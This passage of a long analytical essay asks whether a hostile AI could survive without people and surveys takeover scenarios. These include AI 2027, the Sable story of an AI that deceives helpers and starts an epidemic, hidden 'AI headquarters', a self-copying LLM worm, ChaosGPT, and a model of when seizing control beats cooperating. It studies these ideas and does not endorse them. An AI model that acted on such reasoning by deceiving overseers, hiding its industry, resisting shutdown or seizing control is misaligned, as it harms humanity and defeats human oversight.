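where *D* is the electric charge needed per square centimetre, *A* is the area to expose and *I* is the current in the beam. Take a charge of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a large AI chip with an area of 8 square centimetres, and a beam of 10 nanoamperes. If the beam has to cover the whole area, one layer takes about 22 hours. A chip with 50 such layers would take 46 days, so one machine could make about eight chips a year.

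No company would make chips with electron beams if it could buy the optical machines. Byrnes imagines that an AI might fill square-kilometre warehouses with millions of electron-beam machines. By the same arithmetic, a million of them could make about eight million chips a year. The AI could start with far fewer. If it had 100,000 chips and lost 4% of them a year, it would need about 500 machines to replace the losses, and fewer if it settled for older, less detailed designs.

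Electron-beam machines would simplify only one stage of chip-making, and the other stages would still need their own machines and materials. Each electron-beam machine would also need a vacuum pump, an electron source and control electronics, so the parts list would still be long. Byrnes is right that a smaller supply chain than today's could work, but nobody has built a minimal version to show how small it could be.

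He also suggests that an AI might eventually replace silicon chips with something like brains grown in vats, since brains are computing devices that grow from ordinary food and oxygen. It would then need hardly any of the chip industry, but first it would have to make major discoveries in biology with whatever laboratories and chips it had left.

### Why an AI might still prefer to wait

The possibility of rebuilding weakens the dependence argument considerably. An AI that caused human extinction before it had its own chip factories might still survive. But Jeffrey Heninger wrote for AI Impacts that it would be taking a risk, and the size of the risk depends mostly on what the AI starts with. A single flood might end an attempt that began with two robots and a gaming computer, while several thousand robots spread over a dozen solar-powered sites would have a good chance of rebuilding.

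Gwern doubts that rebuilding from salvage would be an AI's first choice, and compares it to chemotherapy, which people accept only because the alternative is worse. Most AIs would do better to keep the existing factories running and take them over intact. The most likely exception is an AI under immediate threat that already has some robots and its own power supply.

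## Ways an AI could become independent before acting

Unless it survived on salvage, an AI would have to become independent while people were still alive and able to stop it. People might automate the AI supply chain themselves, for profit or military advantage, and the AI could wait for them to do so. It might instead gain control of a country or some well-protected property and build its own industry there, or get people to build it by hiring and deceiving them. It might also invent microscopic machines that made most of today's industry unnecessary.

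### Waiting for people to build it

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of an AI that waits to act. In the scenario, an American company builds a series of increasingly capable AIs, whose goals drift from what the company intended. By late 2027 the newest, Agent-5, could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it continues to be useful to them.

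In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American military leaders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans production and most regulations do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. Most of the new capacity is used to build more. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

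At this stage the zones still buy from the rest of the world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the robot economy to need its own mines and power once it is about as large as the human economy. They estimate that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in size about once a year, and faster if it traded with people. At one doubling a year, a robot economy that began at 1% of the size of the human economy would match it in about six and a half years.

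The estimate rests partly on a comparison with car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory mostly assembles parts from other companies, and it doesn't build more car factories. The scenario also mentions insects and bacteria, which copy themselves much faster. They show that rapid copying is physically possible, but not that an industry of mines and chip factories could copy itself quickly.

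Current robot production gives another check on the scenario. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, production would reach a million a month in about 2030, more than a year later than in the scenario. But such fast growth from a tiny base may not last. Robot arms are an older industry, which made about 570,000 in 2025 and doubles its production only every eight years. At that rate, it would take 35 years to reach a million arms a month. Neither projection accounts for a superintelligence running the expansion.

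According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics think regulations and the time needed to build factories would stretch automation over decades. An arms race might persuade governments to waive the regulations, but it would not speed up physical steps in construction such as the setting of concrete. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the AI 2027 scenario close to the most likely course of events, though their team's median dates for artificial general intelligence ranged from 2028 to 2035.

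A patient AI could accept a later date. In the scenario, everyone eventually realises that the AIs would win a fight, but people trust them more with every week that passes without one. The AI loses very little by waiting, because hardly anybody is trying to stop it and it becomes better able to manage without people each month.

### Taking a country or a protected site

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, wanted a scenario for readers who doubt that superintelligence or microscopic robots are possible. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI takes power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician. It then has robots build more robots, including humanoid ones that can operate machinery designed for people, before attacking other countries. Turchin thinks this buildup might take about a year and that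 chip factories would be the main difficulty.

He does not explain the figure, and it looks much too short. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction to mass production, even with TSMC's experienced engineers and suppliers all over the world. No country has the whole chip industry. An AI that controlled the Netherlands would have the chip-machine maker ASML, but it would still need mirrors from Germany and chip factories like those in Taiwan. It would have to keep trading with the countries it planned to attack, or rebuild their industries at home.

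Turchin accepts that the AI's country would be most vulnerable during the build-up, and that the robot industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. The delay would also give other AIs time to take over countries of their own.

Holden Karnofsky's argument, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), requires much less territory. He assumes that the AIs are no cleverer than people but extremely numerous. Training the first human-level AI might take 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, and running one copy might take 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computers that trained it could therefore run copies for a total of

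10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds

or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each.

Because people could still unplug the servers, Karnofsky suggests that the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might own it on their behalf, which would give the authorities little reason to investigate. The AIs might also make a deal with a government. In time the site could become dangerous enough that outsiders would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

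Such a site would protect the AIs from shutdown, but they would still need to do most of the industrial work required for independence. A rented data centre gets its electricity from the public grid and its chips from Taiwan. A small country that is hard to invade may also depend on imports for food and fuel. Karnofsky expects the AIs to set up factories and make robots, but he tries to show only that they could defeat humanity, not that they could then survive without it.

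### Hiring and deceiving people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Scott Alexander summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Copies of Sable escape from the company that made it and run on rented computers. Sable steals money and recruits helpers, some of whom believe it is their boyfriend, to set up automated robot factories. It decides against killing everyone, because the data centres would stop working without people to maintain them.

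Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the competence claim, yet his fictional AI, Sable, reasons just as Jeffrey Heninger thought a prudent AI would. Sable makes people hand over the economy by starting an epidemic that causes widespread illness without killing people immediately. Governments give it huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and companies replace sick workers with AI. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, because it has either enough factories and robot workers to keep its computers running or a form of nanotechnology.

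An AI could easily hire people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks. Its founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, although The Decoder thinks the site is probably a joke. But a chip factory needs thousands of skilled people who turn up every day for years, and people hired for errands could not replace them.

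The more people who know about a plan, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each helper who knows the plan has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With two such helpers, the chance of exposure that year is about 2%. With 100, it is 63% (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), and with 1,000, exposure is practically certain. An AI could avoid this by telling its helpers nothing, but then the project would have to look like an ordinary business to everyone who works on it.

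In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus objects that the story works only because nobody notices what Sable is doing. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. The epidemic lasts for years, and no one suspects an AI. The company does no real safety testing, although Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Kraus considers this inattention unrealistic even in 2025, and less plausible still in a world with AI as capable as Sable. He is probably right, though closer attention would not guarantee catching a real Sable.

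Alexander makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the theft and the epidemic are unnecessary because investors would compete to build automated factories for a superintelligence anyway. If he is right, an AI that recruited secret helpers would take a large risk to get something people were about to give it.

### Building with microscopic machines

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That could be enough only if the AI could do without most existing industry.

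Another part of the supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, explains why they think it could. Living cells already do much of what a self-sufficient machine would have to do. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight, and can double in number in less than a day. Inside them, structures called ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions. An AI that understood proteins well enough might design some that could make tools out of stronger materials, then use those tools to make better ones, until it had machines that could place individual atoms. Eric Drexler analysed such machines in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, his calculations allow for tiny factories that double in number every hour.

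Nearly all the delay would come before the first of these machines worked, because making more would be quick. A machine the size of a small algal cell would weigh about 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms, so 60 doublings would produce a tonne of them. That would take two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one a day.

The AI would also need hardware and electricity. Turchin points out that an AI could not move its computations into living tissue, so one that had mastered biotechnology might still depend on data centres and the grid. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the more advanced machines to join together and build large structures, including power stations. That would end the dependence, but it would require many more inventions.

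How long the first machine would take depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments. Suppose people would need *D* years of thinking and *E* years of experiments. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast and finds ways to cut the experimental time by a factor of *r*, the project takes

*T* = *D* / *s* + *E* / *r*

If the work takes 20 years of thinking at human speed and 10 years of experiments, an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people would finish the thinking in less than a day. But if *r* is 1, it would still have to wait 10 years for the experiments. To finish in a year, it would have to speed them up about tenfold.

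Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there would be some delay. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI could make *r* large. It could get more out of existing data, replace some tests with simulations and run others in parallel, and use its first experiments to build faster equipment. If it were still unsure how nature worked, it might design a machine that would work under any of the remaining possibilities. They note that engineers take this kind of care with space probes, which are very expensive to test by trial and error.

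Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are less encouraging than they suggest. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods, but it still took 13 years. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little data, but he was looking for a few equations, whereas a self-copying machine would need thousands of parts to work together. Yudkowsky and Soares write, about a proposed artificial blood cell, that a first attempt at a design that new and complex is almost certain to have problems. The AI would have to find those problems, and some might appear only when it tried to build the machine.

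*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that people do not know enough about nanomachines for anyone to design a self-copying one that works first time. An AI would need good laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports of how each one failed, and it could not replace people until it had a working machine. Engineers can design a circuit board on a computer and have it work straight away, but the essay says they can do this because other people have already tested the components.

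Much of the dispute is about simulation. Physicists know the laws that govern molecules, so a computer could in principle replace the laboratory, but exact calculations quickly become impossible as the number of particles grows. Describing 300 particles with two possible states each can require 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Chemists instead use approximations, which they check against experiments. A superintelligence would probably find much better approximations, but it would need to know when to trust them.

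Kraus thinks that the methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe could save a lot of time, but that self-copying factories might still be difficult, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether or when anyone could build with atomic precision. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a given population of AIs would need to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI could think of one public example, Damon Binder's study of a simple solar power system that could double in size within weeks if robot labour were plentiful. No comparable study exists for nanotechnology, so anyone who says an AI could develop it in a month, or would need decades, is mostly guessing.

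Yudkowsky and Soares call their own view a guess too, and say that the argument of their book does not depend on it.

### Whether people would notice

Heninger gave no measurements for his claim, in the AI Impacts essay, that people would spot a chip factory or a private grid more easily than a lie. Rough estimates of power use suggest that he is right about large industry:

| What the AI would have to hide | Power it might use | Roughly equal to |
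|---|---|---|
| A biology laboratory | 100 kilowatts | An office building |
| A data centre running a million AIs | 70 megawatts | 60,000 American homes |
| Robot industry 1% as large as the world economy | 200 gigawatts | Three times France's electricity supply |
| Robot industry as large as the world economy | 20 terawatts | All the energy people use |

The data centre figure uses Karnofsky's assumption about the computing power each AI needs and counts only the chips. The figures for robot industry assume it uses as much energy relative to its size as today's economy does.

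Turchin suggests that an AI might put its robot industry underground, but the industry would still give off heat, which other governments would notice long before it was as large as the world economy. Karnofsky's headquarters would be much less conspicuous, because it could pass for an ordinary data centre. A secret chip factory would be harder to hide, because only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and it would know who had bought them. A laboratory would be the easiest to hide, but that route depends most on unproven science.

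None of this would help if the AI built its industry openly. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile. Suppose also that half of hostile AIs might secretly build a chip factory, but only 1% of friendly ones would. If people discover that the AI has built one in secret, they should raise their estimate to about 85%. But if its owners have asked it to run a chip factory, a friendly AI would do so as readily as a hostile one, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

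People might also discover the AI's intentions in other ways. In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs that Agent-5's predecessor is working against them, and in October 2027 somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. There is a public outcry, and foreign governments demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company is only two months behind, so the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. In the scenario's alternative ending, the company slows down and people remain in control.

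Writers disagree about which ending is more realistic. Kraus expects job losses, scams and other visible harms to alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives, and thinks governments might then act. He quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", and says the claim would need a book of its own to assess. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win.

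An early warning would be much more useful than a late one. In the version of *AI 2027* where the committee votes to continue, people probably have their last real chance to keep control in December 2027, even though the robots still need human builders for much of the following year.

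## How close AI is to running its own supply chain

The most direct debate about when AI could do without people was in 2026 between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, whose forecasts are about forty years apart.

### The two forecasts

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five, and that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably go on growing for centuries. Lee thinks it could plausibly happen in 20 years at the earliest, and puts the chance by then below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

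Cotra and Lee disagree much less about how intelligent AI will become. Lee said before the debate that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough robot bodies.

Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI will probably outperform the best human experts at any work that can be done remotely on a computer. Such AIs could direct human workers to build robots. Within a year or two, she thinks, they might control enough machinery to run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials.

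Lee's forecast comes from years of writing about robots that took longer than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship was using small wheeled robots to deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, though he suspects maintenance costs and thin profit margins. Nobody has yet built a robot with all the abilities of a human body, and Lee thinks that once someone does, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap ones.

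Cotra replies in Planned Obsolescence that the AI industry adopts technology faster than most. It faces less regulation than businesses that sell to the public, it is already trying to automate its own research, and it could buy suppliers that lag behind. She doubts that adoption would take more than a couple of years once the AI was capable enough. This describes AI companies and chip designers fairly well, but electricity companies and mines less well, and no AI company could easily buy all of those.

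Arguments like these rarely change anyone's mind. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the two camps reason from different periods of history. People who expect slow change point to the past 150 years, when rich economies grew by about 2% a year even as electricity, television and computers arrived. People who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC.

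### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI could take over a great deal of its own supply chain without being self-sufficient. To describe the stages in between, Cotra asks in a later Planned Obsolescence post what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it. She defines three thresholds:

- Adequacy: the machines can produce something without people, however little.
- Parity: taking away the AIs would reduce output more than taking away the people.
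- Supremacy: taking away the people would increase output.

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person partnered with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by playing every move their own program chooses.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research, which makes better models, and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. That gives six milestones:

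| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years | Before mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of parity | After mid-2032 |

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) gives the parity dates as her medians. The other entries are less precise, and the dates for production adequacy and supremacy follow only from the order in which she expects the milestones.

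Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives later medians of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts its median for almost complete automation of AI research in late 2032. These forecasts are fairly close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The forecasters read and build on each other's work, and Cotra works at METR.

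The gap between two medians can overstate how long the second milestone is likely to take after the first. Each milestone has a small chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up, which pushes the later median further back. Redwood's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart. But if research parity arrives before 2035, Redwood expects the second milestone about 1.75 years later. Similarly, Cotra may expect production parity to follow research parity by less than the two and a half years between her dates.

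Reaching adequacy in production would not make AI self-sufficient if its chips broke faster than the machines could replace them. Suppose that the industry normally makes new chips equal to a fraction *g* of the existing stock each year, that a fraction *r* of the stock fails each year, and that losing all the people would cut production by a fraction *h*. The stock holds steady or grows only if

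*g* × (1 − *h*) ≥ *r*

If *g* is 50% and *r* is 4%, as on the Titan supercomputer, the industry can lose up to 92% of its output and still replace its chips. An industry that lost 95% would still pass the adequacy test, even though its stock of chips would slowly shrink. It could even have reached parity, if losing the AIs would have reduced output by more. This may partly explain why Cotra's date for production parity is earlier than the ten-year, 50% forecast she gave Lee.

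Research adequacy should come first, but nobody will know exactly when, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just manage it. When Cotra wrote the post, she thought AI agents left to do all the research would probably get stuck within weeks. Later evidence is mixed. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The people who wrote the papers graded the AI's attempts and rejected both. The AI handled the engineering but settled on an approach too early and found nothing new. The same newsletter also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science.

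One explanation is that AI does best where it can check its own work quickly. Redwood Research found that agents could do 3 to 12 months' worth of useful programming on their own when they could keep testing the result, even though they often made poor decisions. Factory work offers fewer quick tests. An agent can rerun a program's tests in seconds, but a wafer takes about three months to go through a chip factory.

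### Robot bodies and robot brains

Cotra thinks inadequate AI is the main thing holding robots back, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful almost immediately. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. Robots can dance, because large movements are mostly a matter of physics, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record the data a robot would need to learn human touch. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, much as some self-driving cars use lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

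Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is mostly cost, and mass production might solve it. If not, engineers still need to discover how to build one.

Recent results in robot learning support her view of the brains. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports a test in which the company's models had to make a four-legged robot do a series of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of them alone, and people working with its help took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one alone in under ten minutes, though Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics. But the test required little delicate handling, and the task Opus 4.7 failed was moving a ball back to where the ball had started.

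Folding laundry is a better test of how well robots handle objects. According to Clark, robots from a start-up called Sunday folded nine types of garment with a success rate of 99.1%, or about one failure in 110 attempts. That is good enough for shirts, which a robot can refold. A repair with 50 steps, each with the same success rate, would succeed on the first try only about 64% of the time (0.991<sup>50</sup>). The robot would need to notice its mistakes and correct them before they damaged anything.

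Robot hands may matter less than one would think from the argument about them. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### How long robots last, and how many there are

Lee is just as worried about repairs. A prototype that costs a million dollars might run for an hour or two on its battery and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He says nobody will find a robot worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out every week.

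A short working life also limits how many robots can exist at once. If production is steady, the number in working order is roughly

working robots = robots made per year × average life in years

At ten million robots a year, the average life makes an enormous difference:

| Average working life | Robots in working order |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 190,000 |
| 6 months | 5 million |
| 5 years | 50 million |

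Repairs would lengthen the robots' lives, but somebody or something would have to do them.

Epoch AI thinks that if humanoid robots became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand for them was almost unlimited, factories could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world now makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none were used for anything else.

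These figures leave little room for delay in Cotra's dates. If robot production reached ten million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, factories would make about 26 million more robots by mid-2032. That would be enough if an AI civilisation needed millions of robot bodies, as Cotra thinks, but might not be if it needed tens of millions. Epoch AI assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out robots that build robots, so a superintelligence might expand production faster. But Epoch AI's scenario also depends on robots being very useful by the end of 2027, and few robots do useful work now.

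The number of robots is growing. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, the market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. If shipments grow by another 45% in the fourth quarter, as they did in the third, the 2026 total will be about 61,000, nearly four times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

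Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts the total for the first half of 2026 above 22,000, which fits Counterpoint's figure. But the head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in those six months, as Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The two counts may include different machines. The Chinese company PrimeBOT says it made 5,000 "personal robots" in 14 days, according to Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, but these are consumer products for places such as homes, shops and schools.

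The evidence that humanoid robots do useful work is much weaker. Counterpoint found that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were really working. Most of the rest were for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids for longer than almost any other company, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its flagship customer. It also has an order for 1,000 robots at about $300,000 each, but the buyer is a related party and delivery starts in 2027.

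Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. The rise has begun, but he was imagining robots that people buy because they are cheap and reliable workers. A robot's ability to greet visitors at a theme park is little evidence of whether robots could run a mine.

### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects most automation to come from machines simpler than humanoid robots. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor costs less than a humanoid and is easier to repair. It might do 90% of a task, and the company can hire a person to carry boxes to it. Over time, machines might do 95% to 99% of every job while people did the rest. An AI that killed those people would still lose all the output, because no job could be finished without them.

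The last few per cent can also take a surprisingly long time. Ten years ago, Lee says, Waymo's self-driving car software already handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

Chip factories, power stations and data centres all seem to automate most of their routine work but depend on people for upkeep. In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between machines and software schedules the work, while people mostly maintain the equipment. Power stations and data centres run largely on automatic controls but rely on people to replace broken parts. None of these places is close to being able to keep running without people if something breaks and no robot can fix it.

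Collier and Cotra think companies have strong reasons to automate the remaining work in chip factories. TSMC cannot keep up with the demand for AI chips, and new American factories have trouble finding trained staff. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but doubts that a shortage of physical labour limits them. If the shortage is of tacit knowledge instead, more robots would not help much.

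In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to identify everything an AI would need to survive without people, and listed 21 technologies, including self-repair, energy supply, spare parts and self-replication. Several early chatbots rated how hard each would be to achieve, with and without human help, on a scale whose top level meant more than a century. Yamakawa concluded that an AI working alone would probably need more than 100 years, although human help could shorten this considerably.

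That seems to support Lee, but the ratings deserve very little weight. Google's Gemini produced two contradictory sets, one rating every technology as harder without people and the other rating every technology as easier. One of the ChatGPT versions had no information about events after September 2021. The list also includes ethical judgement, which got some of the highest difficulty ratings, though an AI would not need it to keep its chips running. Yamakawa warns readers not to put too much trust in the results. Companies are also giving AI the sort of help that the study found would speed it up.

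### Programs that copy themselves

AI can already reproduce as software. Clark describes a prototype worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. The worm uses a language model to work out how to break into each computer. It runs the model on captured machines that have powerful enough GPUs, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account.

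In the tests, the worm found a weakness in about 80% of attempts, exploited it in 53% of those cases, and then copied itself in 88% of the cases that remained. Overall, about 37% of attempts succeeded (0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88). The researchers had given it special tools for each stage, including the copying. But its copies work independently, so shutting down one server would not stop them all.

The researchers call such threats self-sustaining. The worm can keep going without its makers, but it still depends on other people to buy the computers it runs on, pay for their electricity and replace their broken parts. If everyone died, the worm would lose most of its computers when the grid failed, probably within a day. It also cannot make chips, so if each copy needs its own GPU and the worm can break into a million GPUs, there can never be more than a million copies.

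Software replication therefore makes an AI harder to switch off but no less dependent on people. The worm can use people's computers without their consent or knowledge, but it needs them to keep those computers running. A more capable program might copy itself to a site with its own power supply, but it would still need robots there to make repairs without people.

### How many people the AIs need

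Cotra would like someone to estimate how many people's work the AI population needs, and to track the number over time. She guesses that it is tens of millions today, and Lee did not dispute this. A proper estimate would require working out what people and machines each do throughout the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* makes a start on this for AI research by dividing the work into more than 60 tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one. Cotra suggests asking similar questions about TSMC's factories and the power industry.

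The number of people needed would fall more slowly than the share of work that people do. Suppose 30 million people are needed today. If machines took over 99% of the work, 300,000 would still be needed, and reducing that to 3,000 would take 99.99% automation. If the industry also grew a hundredfold, it would need 30 million people again even with 99% automation. Lee expects something like this, with companies automating most of each job, hiring people for the rest and then expanding. But an AI that wanted only to survive could let most of that industry stop, so it would need far fewer people than the industry employed.

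If 50,000 mines, substations and factories each needed a person for ten minutes a day, the work would add up to only about a thousand full-time jobs. But the AIs might need nearly 50,000 people, because the sites would be far apart and one person cannot work in both Chile and Taiwan on the same day. This is why Lee thinks a thousand people would be far too few. The workers would also need food and medical care, which other people now provide.

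Lee accepts that AI could run a whole society through human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people would refuse. The skill these workers need matters as well as their number. If an AI needed 3,000 workers, it could use almost anyone for unskilled labor, but it would have to keep those same 3,000 people if they were chip engineers it specifically depended on.

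If an AI needed only thousands of people to run its supply chain, it might coerce or recruit them, as Cotra points out. It would no longer need a working economy of billions of people, so its dependence would give it a reason to spare only a tiny part of humanity. Three thousand people, for example, is about one in every 2.7 million. AI could reach this point years before it became self-sufficient.

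It might also be hard to tell when AI had become able to run its supply chain without people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd tasks throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure whether those people are irreplaceable. A company could partly test this by keeping all its staff out of one factory for a month, but the factory would still get electricity and spare parts from places where people were working.

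## AI systems that might act without being able to survive

An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would almost certainly stop working soon afterwards, because robots cannot yet run its power stations or make its chips. That would deter an AI that understood this and valued its future. But some AIs might not care about their future, and others might wrongly believe they could survive without people. An AI might also attack because somebody ordered it to, or because it expected its developers to delete it anyway.

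### Goals that end soon

Jeffrey Heninger's argument at AI Impacts applies to AIs with long-term goals. An AI with only short-term goals would lose nothing if the power grid failed after it had achieved them, but it would also have less reason to attack.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice mathematically. An AI earns a reward *r* in every period that it runs, and in each period there is a probability *p* that people shut it down for good. It values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward today, so a far-sighted AI has a γ close to 1. The AI can also seize control at once. That costs it *C* and the first period's reward, but it removes the risk of shutdown forever. The two choices are worth:

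Cooperate: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

Seize control: γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*

If γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and seizing control is worth 99*r* − *C*. The AI does better by attacking unless *C*, the cost of attacking, exceeds about 49 periods of reward. If γ is 0.5, cooperating is worth nearly 2*r* and seizing control is worth at most *r*, so the AI should cooperate even if *C* is zero.

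Saklakov assumes the attack always succeeds and the AI then runs forever, but an AI that depends on people could not run forever. Suppose each period is a day, and the far-sighted AI could run for ten days on its generators after killing everyone. Those ten days would be worth about 9.5*r*, compared with 50*r* for cooperating. Even if the attack itself took nothing away from the AI's payoff, attacking would be worth more than cooperating only if the AI could keep running for at least 71 days.

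*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is much less reassuring about short-sighted AIs. It considers scenarios in which people are progressively weaker, and the bleakest involves a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. Saklakov's short-sighted AI is safe because attacking people would bring it only later security, with no immediate gain. An AI that could gain immediately by harming people would not have that reason to hold back, and its dependence on them would not matter if it reached its goal before the power failed.

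Few short-term goals require killing anyone, so mass death would more likely be a side effect. An agent told to keep one company's servers running through a power shortage might cut off electricity to hospitals and water pumps. That could kill many people, but the agent would have no reason to kill the survivors.

### Attacks ordered by people

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer set up ChaosGPT, a version of a program that let OpenAI's language models plan and carry out a series of steps. The programmer gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons, posted about them on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI, which refused. It did not come close to hurting anyone, and it had no plan for keeping its servers running after the people who ran them were dead.

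The argument that an AI would not kill the people it depends on does not apply to a more capable future model if a person makes the decision to attack. A perfectly obedient AI would follow an order to kill everyone even if it could not survive without people, because it would have no long-term goals of its own to protect. Developers train their models to refuse such orders, but anyone with a copy of the weights can often retrain the model to comply.

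Very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves, but some groups have wanted to kill huge numbers of people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The attack would have killed far more if the cult had been better at making and spreading the gas, and an AI might supply that skill. The group's members could supply any patience and long-term planning the AI lacked. Such a group would probably not control power stations or robots, so its best chance of killing billions would be something that spreads by itself, such as a disease.

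### AIs that overrate themselves

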